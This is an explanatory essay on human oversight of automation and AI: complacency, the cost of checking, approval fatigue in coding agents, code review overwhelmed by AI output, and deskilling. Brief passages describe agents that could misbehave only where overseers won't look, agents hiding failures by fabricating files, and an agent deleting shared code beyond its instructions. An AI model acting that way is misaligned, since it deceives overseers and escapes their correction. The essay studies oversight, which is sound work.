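They also remain far behind. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, and says that no human player has exceeded 3,900. These are Elo ratings, which predict the weaker player's average score from the gap between the two, d:

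expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

With a gap of 1,285 points, the weaker player would win about one game in 1,600. Go professionals have gained skill and perhaps understanding from AI, but these studies give no evidence that a program would play better with their help.

### How games differ from other work

Edwards calls correspondence chess "the canary in the coal mine" and expects doctors, lawyers and accountants to come under similar pressure within a decade. But chess and Go leave a person unusually little to contribute. The player and the program have the same information about the position, so the player can't supply a fact the program has no access to, as Meehl's observer could with the broken leg. The rules also fix the aim of the game, so nobody can improve the result as the hospital director did, by deciding what the system should try to achieve.

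Games also make learning from a machine unusually easy. A player can ask a program about any move and get an answer within seconds, and the program's record of wins is a good reason to take the answer seriously. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because new ideas are easier to test there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. A Go professional who tries an unfamiliar opening sees how it turns out by the end of the game, and can then review each move with the program. A doctor who tries an unfamiliar treatment suggested by an AI system may wait years to see how her patients do, and even then something other than the treatment could explain the results.

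## Why do people stop checking machines that are usually right?

Outside games, people who supervise a reliable machine may go months without seeing it make a mistake. Psychologists who study pilots and plant operators have found that people in this position tend to stop checking. They stop mainly because their attention is limited, not because they are lazy, and checking a machine that is nearly always right can take more effort than it is worth.

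### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers often automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that in industrial plants and aircraft this usually means watching the machine for faults and taking over when it fails. She argued that automation leaves people badly prepared for both tasks.

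Reliable machines are hard to monitor because so little happens. Vigilance experiments have found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display where little changes. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Operators were traditionally made to write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

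An operator who has only been watching a plant finds it hard to take over when the alarm sounds, because he doesn't have a picture of its current state in his head. People who ran a plant by hand kept such a picture, and some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build one up. The automatic controller may also have compensated for the fault, hiding it until it was too big to control. Faults often call for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than usual, but his skills may have faded from disuse.

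Even an alert and well-practised operator would struggle to check the computer's decisions. The company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than he does. It weighs more factors, and does it faster, so he can't follow each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If his judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to approve them either, and Bainbridge concluded that the monitor has "an impossible task".

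That conclusion is too strong for work that people can check. An operator who couldn't have calculated the best settings for a reactor can still see that it is overheating. The argument is most convincing for work that people can neither do nor check, like the forty-year pension plan.

### Complacency and bias in the laboratory

Automation complacency is monitoring a machine less because it is usually right. Automation bias is acting on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). A pilot who stops looking at his engine gauges because the warning system has always worked is complacent, even if the engines are fine. If an engine then overheats without a warning and he misses it, he has made an error of omission. If the system gives a false fire warning and he shuts down a healthy engine despite normal gauge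 readings, he has made an error of commission.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants in a simple flight simulation steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Participants had to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed the same throughout for some participants, and for others it switched every ten minutes between catching 87.5% of malfunctions and catching 56.25%. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at noticing its failures. They caught about a third of them, while people with the variable system caught about 82%.

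When participants only had to watch the gauges, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. This seems to contradict the vigilance research, but failures were common in this experiment. Even at its best, the system missed one malfunction in eight. Parasuraman and colleagues showed that other work draws attention away from a steady machine, but not that a person with no other work could keep watching for an error that comes once a month.

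Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students flew a simulated flight using gauges that were always correct, and some also had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When it recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

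Airline pilots made the same kinds of error. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, gave them a false engine-fire warning in a simulator while the other instruments showed a normal engine. The pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there.

### Why experience doesn't protect people

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, traces both complacency and bias to how people divide their attention. Someone with several jobs to do gives most attention to the ones that seem to need it, so she looks less at a machine that works well. Usually nothing goes wrong, which makes it easier to look even less the next time. An obvious failure can restore her attention for a while, but such failures are rarer in more reliable machines.

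Attention also helps explain errors of commission. Some people never look at the instrument that contradicts the machine. Others look but don't take in what it shows, which may be what happened to the pilots who misremembered the fire. Telling people to look at the instruments would help only the first group.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and practice alone did not overcome it. Automation bias also affected experts, and it occurred in teams as well as individuals. Neither training nor instructions prevented it. An expert still has a better chance of recognising a mistake if she looks closely, but her expertise doesn't ensure that she will.

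The experiments on bias concentrate on moments when the machine fails, so they can't show whether people are better off with it overall. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). As the degree of automation rose, people performed better and had less work to do while the machine was working. But when it failed, they performed worse, and they understood less of what was going on. These drawbacks were most likely to appear when the machine chose actions as well as gathering and analysing information.

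These were mostly experiments with simulated control tasks, done well before language models, but AI agents are past that line. A manager who judges an agent by its output in a normal month will see the benefit but may learn nothing about how well her staff would cope if it failed.

### People also ignore good advice

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) describes both "misuse" of automation, meaning overreliance, and "disuse". Bainbridge had earlier reported cases of disuse. At one automated plant, night-shift operators would switch the process to manual unless managers were present. She also cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

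Seeing a machine fail can make people too distrustful. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose whether a bonus would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human overseers can introduce inaccuracies and biases, so a high rate of overrides doesn't prove that oversight is good.

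### When it is rational not to check

Suppose that an AI system processes insurance claims and gets one in 1,000 wrong. Each error costs the insurer $10,000, and a check by an employee catches half of the errors. The value of a check is then

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error = 0.001 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $5.

If the check takes $10 of the employee's time, it makes sense to skip it. With the same figures for the cost of an error and the share caught, the value of checking falls as the system improves:

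| Claims the system gets wrong | Value of one check | Expected loss from 10,000 unchecked claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $50 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 in 500 | $10 | $200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.50 | $10,000 |

If the system gets one claim in 1,000 wrong, the insurer can expect to lose about $100,000 on 10,000 unchecked claims. Checking them all would cost another $100,000 and prevent only $50,000 of the losses, so the insurer saves money by not checking, even though this might look like negligence after the fact. The insurer is also much better off than it was with a system that got one claim in 100 wrong. With that system, checking every claim would have cost $600,000, including the losses from errors the checkers missed. So people may check less simply because the machine has become better.

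Incentives cause more trouble when the person who decides whether to check doesn't bear the full cost of an error. If a check took only $2 of the employee's time, the insurer would gain $3 from each one. But if the employee felt only a tenth of the cost of an error, perhaps through a smaller bonus, the check would be worth 50 cents to her and she would still skip it.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study this conflict with a model in which workers have no biases at all. A worker who has given a task to an AI chooses how much effort, s, to put into checking the result. Her net gain from checking is

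(1 − p_A) × [(b + ℓ) × p_W − C_W] × φ(s) − C_V(s).

The AI is right with probability p_A, and if it is wrong, her effort reveals the error with probability φ(s). If she finds an error, she redoes the task at a cost of C_W and gets it right with probability p_W. The stakes for her are b + ℓ, the benefit of success plus the loss from failure, and C_V(s) is the cost of checking. Unlike the insurance example, the formula reflects that finding an error helps only if she can fix it, which also takes work.

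The employer has its own values for b and ℓ. If its stakes are higher than the worker's, it will usually want more checking than she chooses to do. As p_A approaches 1, the first factor approaches zero, so she gains less from checking. Huang and colleagues also show that a slightly better AI can lead a worker to switch abruptly from doing a task herself to handing it over unchecked, which can leave the employer worse off.

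The model shows that incentives can produce neglect, but not how much of the neglect in real workplaces they explain. Incentives don't explain the pilots' behaviour very well, because looking at another instrument takes a pilot almost no effort and shutting down a healthy engine is a serious mistake.

### Catastrophic and deliberate errors

Checking becomes much more valuable if a few errors could be catastrophic. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes two cases, neither caused by AI, in which a single software change did enormous damage. In 2012 a faulty update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

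Suppose one output in ten million leads to a $460 million loss, which adds $46 to the expected cost of every output. A check that catches half of these errors saves an average of $23 per output, so it is easily worth doing at a cost of $10. It is worth even more if the loss would bankrupt the firm, because averages understate that harm. But an employee who handled 25,000 outputs a year would expect to meet such an error once in 400 years, and her own experience would suggest that checking was a waste of time. Her employer couldn't realistically measure so low an error rate by testing either, so someone would have to justify the checks by working out in advance what could go wrong.

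Deliberate errors are a different problem, because where they occur may depend on where people check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could misbehave only there. The error rate on ordinary work would then be a poor guide to the danger, and a routine check might catch far fewer than half of the errors. If it caught 5% instead of half, its value would fall from $5 to 50 cents. A check at an unpredictable time would be worth more than the formula suggests, because the agent couldn't plan around it and catching one deliberate error would give the employer reason to distrust the system's other work.

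It isn't clear how often current agents do anything like this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from early 2026, attributes several incidents in the company's internal log to overeager models. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. Anthropic wrote at the time that it wasn't seeing models pursue their own goals in practice. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures, for example by fabricating files.

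### Fluent answers

The aids in the flight experiments gave short alerts and recommendations, whereas language models answer in well-written paragraphs, often with sources. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was right. People usually need some knowledge or effort to write clearly and cite sources well, so this shortcut often works for human writing. But a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong, and citations only help readers check an answer if they open them.

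Experienced programmers use shortcuts too. In another study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. People who make these mistakes may be paying close attention, but they are checking something that is easy to see and only loosely connected to whether the work is right.

Mitchell and colleagues worry that training could make this worse. Developers often train models on people's ratings and approvals. If tired reviewers approve answers that sound confident and are easy to skim, training will reward such answers, which will make careful review less likely. The researchers don't show that this has happened.

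### Approving an agent's actions

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to require the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Someone using it for an afternoon might see dozens of permission requests. After that many, people often stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue."

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests; the company's earlier figure was 93%. The approval rate can't show how many people read the requests, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents to them, so they don't approve everything automatically. But judging a plan also depends on what the user wants, which she knows better than Claude does.

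Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for command-line commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

To test whether people were reviewing commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a separate AI model that judges whether an action is dangerous, blocked 89% of the same commands.

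There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than an engineer responsible for her company's database. The sessions that reached 50 requests may also have involved different people or tasks from the shorter ones, so fatigue may explain only part of the decline. And Anthropic published the experiment to support a decision to let the classifier replace most permission requests.

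Still, the gap is very large, and the testers added almost nothing to what the classifier caught. The classifier alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, which would have raised the total to 943. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, most of the testers provided no oversight, even though they had the authority to stop every one of these commands.

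Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who choose manual approval may do different work from people who don't.

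In August 2026 Anthropic began making the classifier the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In the experiment, the classifier blocked as many commands late in a session as early on. But someone still has to notice when it fails, as Bainbridge said of alarms. In a test from early 2026, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Users could have settled that question in seconds because they knew what they had meant.

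Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A user who follows this advice will review the most dangerous commands after she has stopped reviewing the ordinary ones.

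## What happens when AI produces more work than people can read?

The testers who approved dangerous commands could have read each one in a few seconds. Other reviewers fail, however careful they are, because there is too much to read. Suppose a programmer can properly read 400 lines of code an hour and an agent writes 10,000 lines a day. Reading a day's output would take her 25 hours. In an eight-hour day she can read 3,200 lines, so after a five-day week she would be 34,000 lines behind. To keep up, she would have to read 1,250 lines an hour, about three times her careful pace.

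She might have no trouble understanding any of this code, and she could check any piece of it, but there is too much for her to check it all. Researchers who first worked on scalable oversight were thinking about output that people couldn't understand. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand.

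### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. A colleague traditionally reads each one before anyone merges it into the product.

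Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so it's hard to say how much of the increase AI caused. The researchers' main estimate is that it raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. Whatever the cause, the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5.

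| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
| human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests, even though the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to the same months, people commented on 39 of the first 100 and about 65 of the later 310. That increase is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

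The median reviewer kept commenting on about three reviews a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Each person seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review. As with Claude Code's permission requests, an approval alone doesn't show whether the reviewer read what she approved.

Reviewers seem to have been at least as careful with AI-written code as with other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the ones labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

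Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in public code on the code-sharing site GitHub got no review. When there was a review, AI agents did much of the work, and the people involved were often steering an agent rather than assessing its code. *On Autopilot?* (2026), which also studied public code, found that when people worked with AI, contributors with little ownership of a project got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than its core members did. The opposite was true of code that people wrote alone.

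*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than human ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones, though they checked much the same things in both.

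These results can all be true, because people may leave most AI-written code unreviewed but review the rest at least as carefully as human code. A count of rounds per conversation excludes changes that nobody discussed.

### What merge and revert rates can show

The company's usual measures of quality hardly changed. Developers merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request was merged, the developer who opened it was also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. Some of these numbers should have got worse if the company had started shipping a lot of obviously broken code, so they are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

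Merge and revert rates are much weaker evidence that the code was well reviewed. The merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, and would rise to nearly 100% if they approved everything without looking. A revert requires someone to notice a problem, trace it to a particular change, and decide to undo that change rather than patch it. An undiscovered security hole doesn't cause a revert, and neither does code that works today but will be hard to modify in two years.

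The revert rate fell even though developers were undoing more changes, because the total number of pull requests grew faster. At April 2026 levels of AI use, He and colleagues estimate that each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than new features, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

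Even a perfect measure of defects would leave the role of human review unclear. Quality might have held up because the automated reviewers were as good as the people they replaced, or because the human reviews that disappeared had never caught many bugs. A company could find out by having experienced engineers closely read a random sample of the pull requests that no person had reviewed. It would also need to test what its staff know about the code, because programmers learn how their colleagues' work fits together partly by reviewing it, and they could lose that understanding without any increase in reverts.

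### Comments per line in AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for a similar problem in open-source AI software. They collected pull requests from 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations, and compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted about 6,300 lines of code in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026.

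The researchers measured reviewers' attention by counting human comments on the code per 1,000 lines changed, in merged pull requests that someone other than the author had reviewed. The rate was 3.96 in early 2024. By June 2026 it was 1.44 for pull requests with traces of AI use, such as an automatic "Generated with Claude Code" note, and 1.82 for the others. People still reviewed close to 80% of the pull requests without AI traces, about the same share as before, but they left less than half as many comments per line.

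Longer pull requests account for most of that fall. The monthly counts imply that the average reviewed pull request without AI traces grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while its average number of comments fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. Reviewed pull requests with AI traces averaged about 770 lines and also drew about 1.1 comments.

The researchers separately examined 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter, probably with automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and about 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the rate fell less, to a median of about 40%, so some of the overall decline reflects a changing mix of projects.

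Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer may read a file closely and find nothing to say, or an automated reviewer may have already made the obvious points. The line counts also include generated files that nobody would normally read. The traces reveal only some uses of AI, so plenty of the "non-AI" code was probably AI-written too, which may be why both groups declined. Bodkin and colleagues use these results to argue for audits of whether developers understand their own work, but acknowledge that falling comment rates don't prove that understanding has declined. There is solid evidence that people have far more to read, but only suggestive evidence that they are reading less carefully.

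### What the laboratories say about themselves

Leading AI companies keep most of their code private, so evidence about how they review it comes mainly from what they and their staff choose to disclose. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but it is a reasonable guide to how much more code there is to read. If an engineer spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024, reviewing the same share at the same speed would now take eight hours.

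Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up with Claude. It now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed code changes before they can merge. In a test on past code, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. People had missed all of those bugs, so the test is good evidence that the automated reviewer can add to human review. It can't show that the reviewer could replace people, because the sample included none of the bugs that people had caught.

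Anthropic also reports that its staff have been correcting Claude or taking over from it less and less often for a year, even on the hardest tasks. It takes this as a sign that Claude's code works, but staff would also correct the code less if they read less of it. The same problem affects Claude's reported success rate on the most open-ended tasks, which reached 76% in May. A Claude model grades the sessions and counts one as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

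OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often people had to intervene in agents' work, broken down by task length. Only some of these interventions require any understanding of the code, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that such figures don't distinguish a researcher who read the code and found a mistake from one who saw a run fail and asked the agent to try again.

Some researchers are blunter than their employers. In a personal statement on AI risk quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher known as roon wrote that staff have "really no choice" but to have one copy of GPT-6 Astra read what another produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Anthropic quotes an unnamed employee who describes days when everything breaks and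 "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

These are self-reports from a handful of people, and Selsam was trying to raise an alarm. They don't show what share of researchers have stopped reading, or how far automated checking has replaced it. Still, admitting this doesn't obviously make the speakers look good, and their accounts fit the company data from He and colleagues.

A project can also refuse the extra work. In February 2026, the programmer Armin Ronacher described an open-source project called Pi that automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust. This keeps the reading manageable but turns away some good contributions. He also doubted that automating review would remove the bottleneck. If a machine has already reviewed the code as critically as it can, a person who reads it afterwards is looking for what the machine missed.

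### What experts find when they do read

This matters mainly if human reviewers still have something to add. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what close reading by experts can reveal. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model built for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

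They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the authors thought the agents' opening hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them quickly. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six ways of detecting unfamiliar data, dropped them all within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal. Six failed attempts don't rule out that another would work, and Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

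The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the experts, including the one about generalising from six failures. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and mostly called the papers weak rejects when the experts thought they were clear rejects. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again. Both agents had spent less than half of their budget for model use by the end. The experts' main advantage was knowing which criticisms mattered, and METR's staff contributed something similar when they judged the models' evaluation designs.

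Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Several of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. The team also required each agent to produce a paper, which may have led it to write up a negative result. They saw most of the same failures when they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, although that agent found a real-world dataset. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

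The experiment also shows how much expert time this kind of judgement takes. The graders had already spent months on the questions, and Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because grading in such depth takes experts days. If a laboratory ran 100 of these projects at once and each paper took an expert two days to assess, the agents would create 200 days of expert work every six days. That would occupy more than 33 experts working without a day off.

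Experts would need even longer if they had to reconstruct the experiments. These agents supplied a script that reproduced all their results, but many research systems provide less. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

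A laboratory could save its experts' time by having AI reviewers discard the bad papers first. Most of the AI reviewers in this experiment were right to be unimpressed, so they might have been good at this. But one of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendation too much weight. Both finished papers were also bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked as good as one that could recognise sound research.

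## Do people lose skills, or fail to form them, when AI does the work?

The experts who rejected the agents' papers had spent months working on the same questions. A researcher who always gives such work to an agent doesn't get similar practice. Bainbridge also warned in 1983 that people who only watch a machine can lose the skills they need when it fails.

Experts who rely on AI risk deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse, as when an accountant forgets how to close a set of books. Beginners risk never-skilling, the failure to form a skill because a machine did the practice work, as when a trainee has only watched software close the books. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes a further danger in medical training called mis-skilling, where a student learns something wrong that looks like real competence. It cites an experiment in which medical students who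 saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who saw none, and the misled students' confidence stopped tracking whether they were right.

### How to measure a lost skill

A person's results with AI can't show what she could do without it. Her unaided results before and after a period of using AI are more informative, but they can still mislead. A student would have improved in the meantime anyway, and a doctor may have started seeing different patients. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a comparison that avoids both problems. Their "skilling effect" compares people who have had AI for every case until now, and then lose it, with people who never had it:

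λ = Y(1, 1, …, 1, 0) − Y(0, 0, …, 0, 0)

The 1s and 0s list a person's cases in order, with 1 for a case handled with AI and 0 for a case handled without it. Y is the average outcome of the last case. If λ is negative, using AI has left people worse at working without it than they would otherwise have been.

Suppose a large hospital trial produced these scores:

| Doctor's earlier cases | Latest case | Average score |
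|---|---|---|
| without AI | without AI | 80 |
| without AI | with AI | 88 |
| with AI | with AI | 85 |
| with AI | without AI | 74 |

Suppose a doctor scores 80 without ever having used AI, and AI adds 8 points the first time she uses it. Once she is used to it, she scores 85 with it and 74 if the system goes down. The lasting gain from adopting the system is therefore 5 points, and the skilling effect is −6. A trial that switched the AI on for some patients and off for others, with the same doctors throughout, might compare scores close to 85 and 74. It would then report a benefit of about 11 points, more than double the real gain. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with continued use.

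A negative skilling effect can come from deskilling or never-skilling, so researchers also need to test people at the start to tell which. Suppose trainees start with a score of 40, and those who practise alone reach 70, while those who practise with AI reach 55 when tested without it. The skilling effect is −15, even though both groups improved. Comparing only the AI group's scores before and after would show a 15-point improvement.

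The definition covers the first case a doctor handles after losing access to the AI. She might do badly on it because she has lost a skill, or because she is used to having help and takes a while to start searching properly again. Researchers would have to keep testing her for weeks or months to find out which.

### Pilots and accountants

Airline pilots have flown with automation for decades, and their experience suggests that some skills fade faster than others. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their awareness of the situation and their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Pilots' minds also wandered more. Manual skills may have held up better because pilots still usually land by hand, while the flight computer does most of the navigation on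 every flight.

This pattern is awkward for anyone who supervises a machine. A pilot who can hold a damaged aircraft steady still needs to work out which instrument has failed, and that is the skill that declined.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a case of skill loss over a much longer period. A 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team examined a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than a decade. When the company took the system away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. We can't tell from one group how common this is, but a bad week or a change in the kind of work would not easily explain it.

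### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence that AI can deskill experts comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel, looking for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer, and removes the ones she finds. AI systems analyze the camera's video and mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

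*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. From then on, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

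Before they started using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before AI.

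The doctors might have stopped searching as hard because they were used to AI pointing out growths. Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that fit this explanation. In one, people's eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was marking growths. In the other, people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. But the Polish doctors knew the AI was off, and neither experiment tested whether the habit persists when people know that.

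### Did the doctors change, or the patients?

On days with AI, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That is more than they found on days without it, but less than they had found before the system arrived. A randomised trial had found that this device raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If the doctors had only relaxed on days when the AI was off, their rate on the other days should have risen above 28.4%. So perhaps they were also searching less well with the AI on, or the device helped less than it had in the trial, or the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find. (The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could itself be due to chance.)

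The difference in detection may reflect a change in the patients rather than a loss of skill. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme. This let the centres take more people from the waiting list for diagnostic examinations, and the number they examined rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Patients examined without AI in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, but they couldn't fully adjust for why each patient was examined, because 37% of the examinations had no recorded reason.

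*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the study has no data on withdrawal time. Doctors do most of their searching as they slowly pull the camera out, so a faster withdrawal could lower detection without any loss of skill. Zhou also thinks it is unclear whether all of the second group were randomly assigned to an examination without AI.

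The fall was very uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the five women account for about 26 of those. The centre with the highest starting rate also had the largest fall. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, where a group that did unusually well partly through luck returns to its normal level. Regression to the mean is a weaker explanation for the fall across all four centres, since nobody chose them for an unusually good three months.

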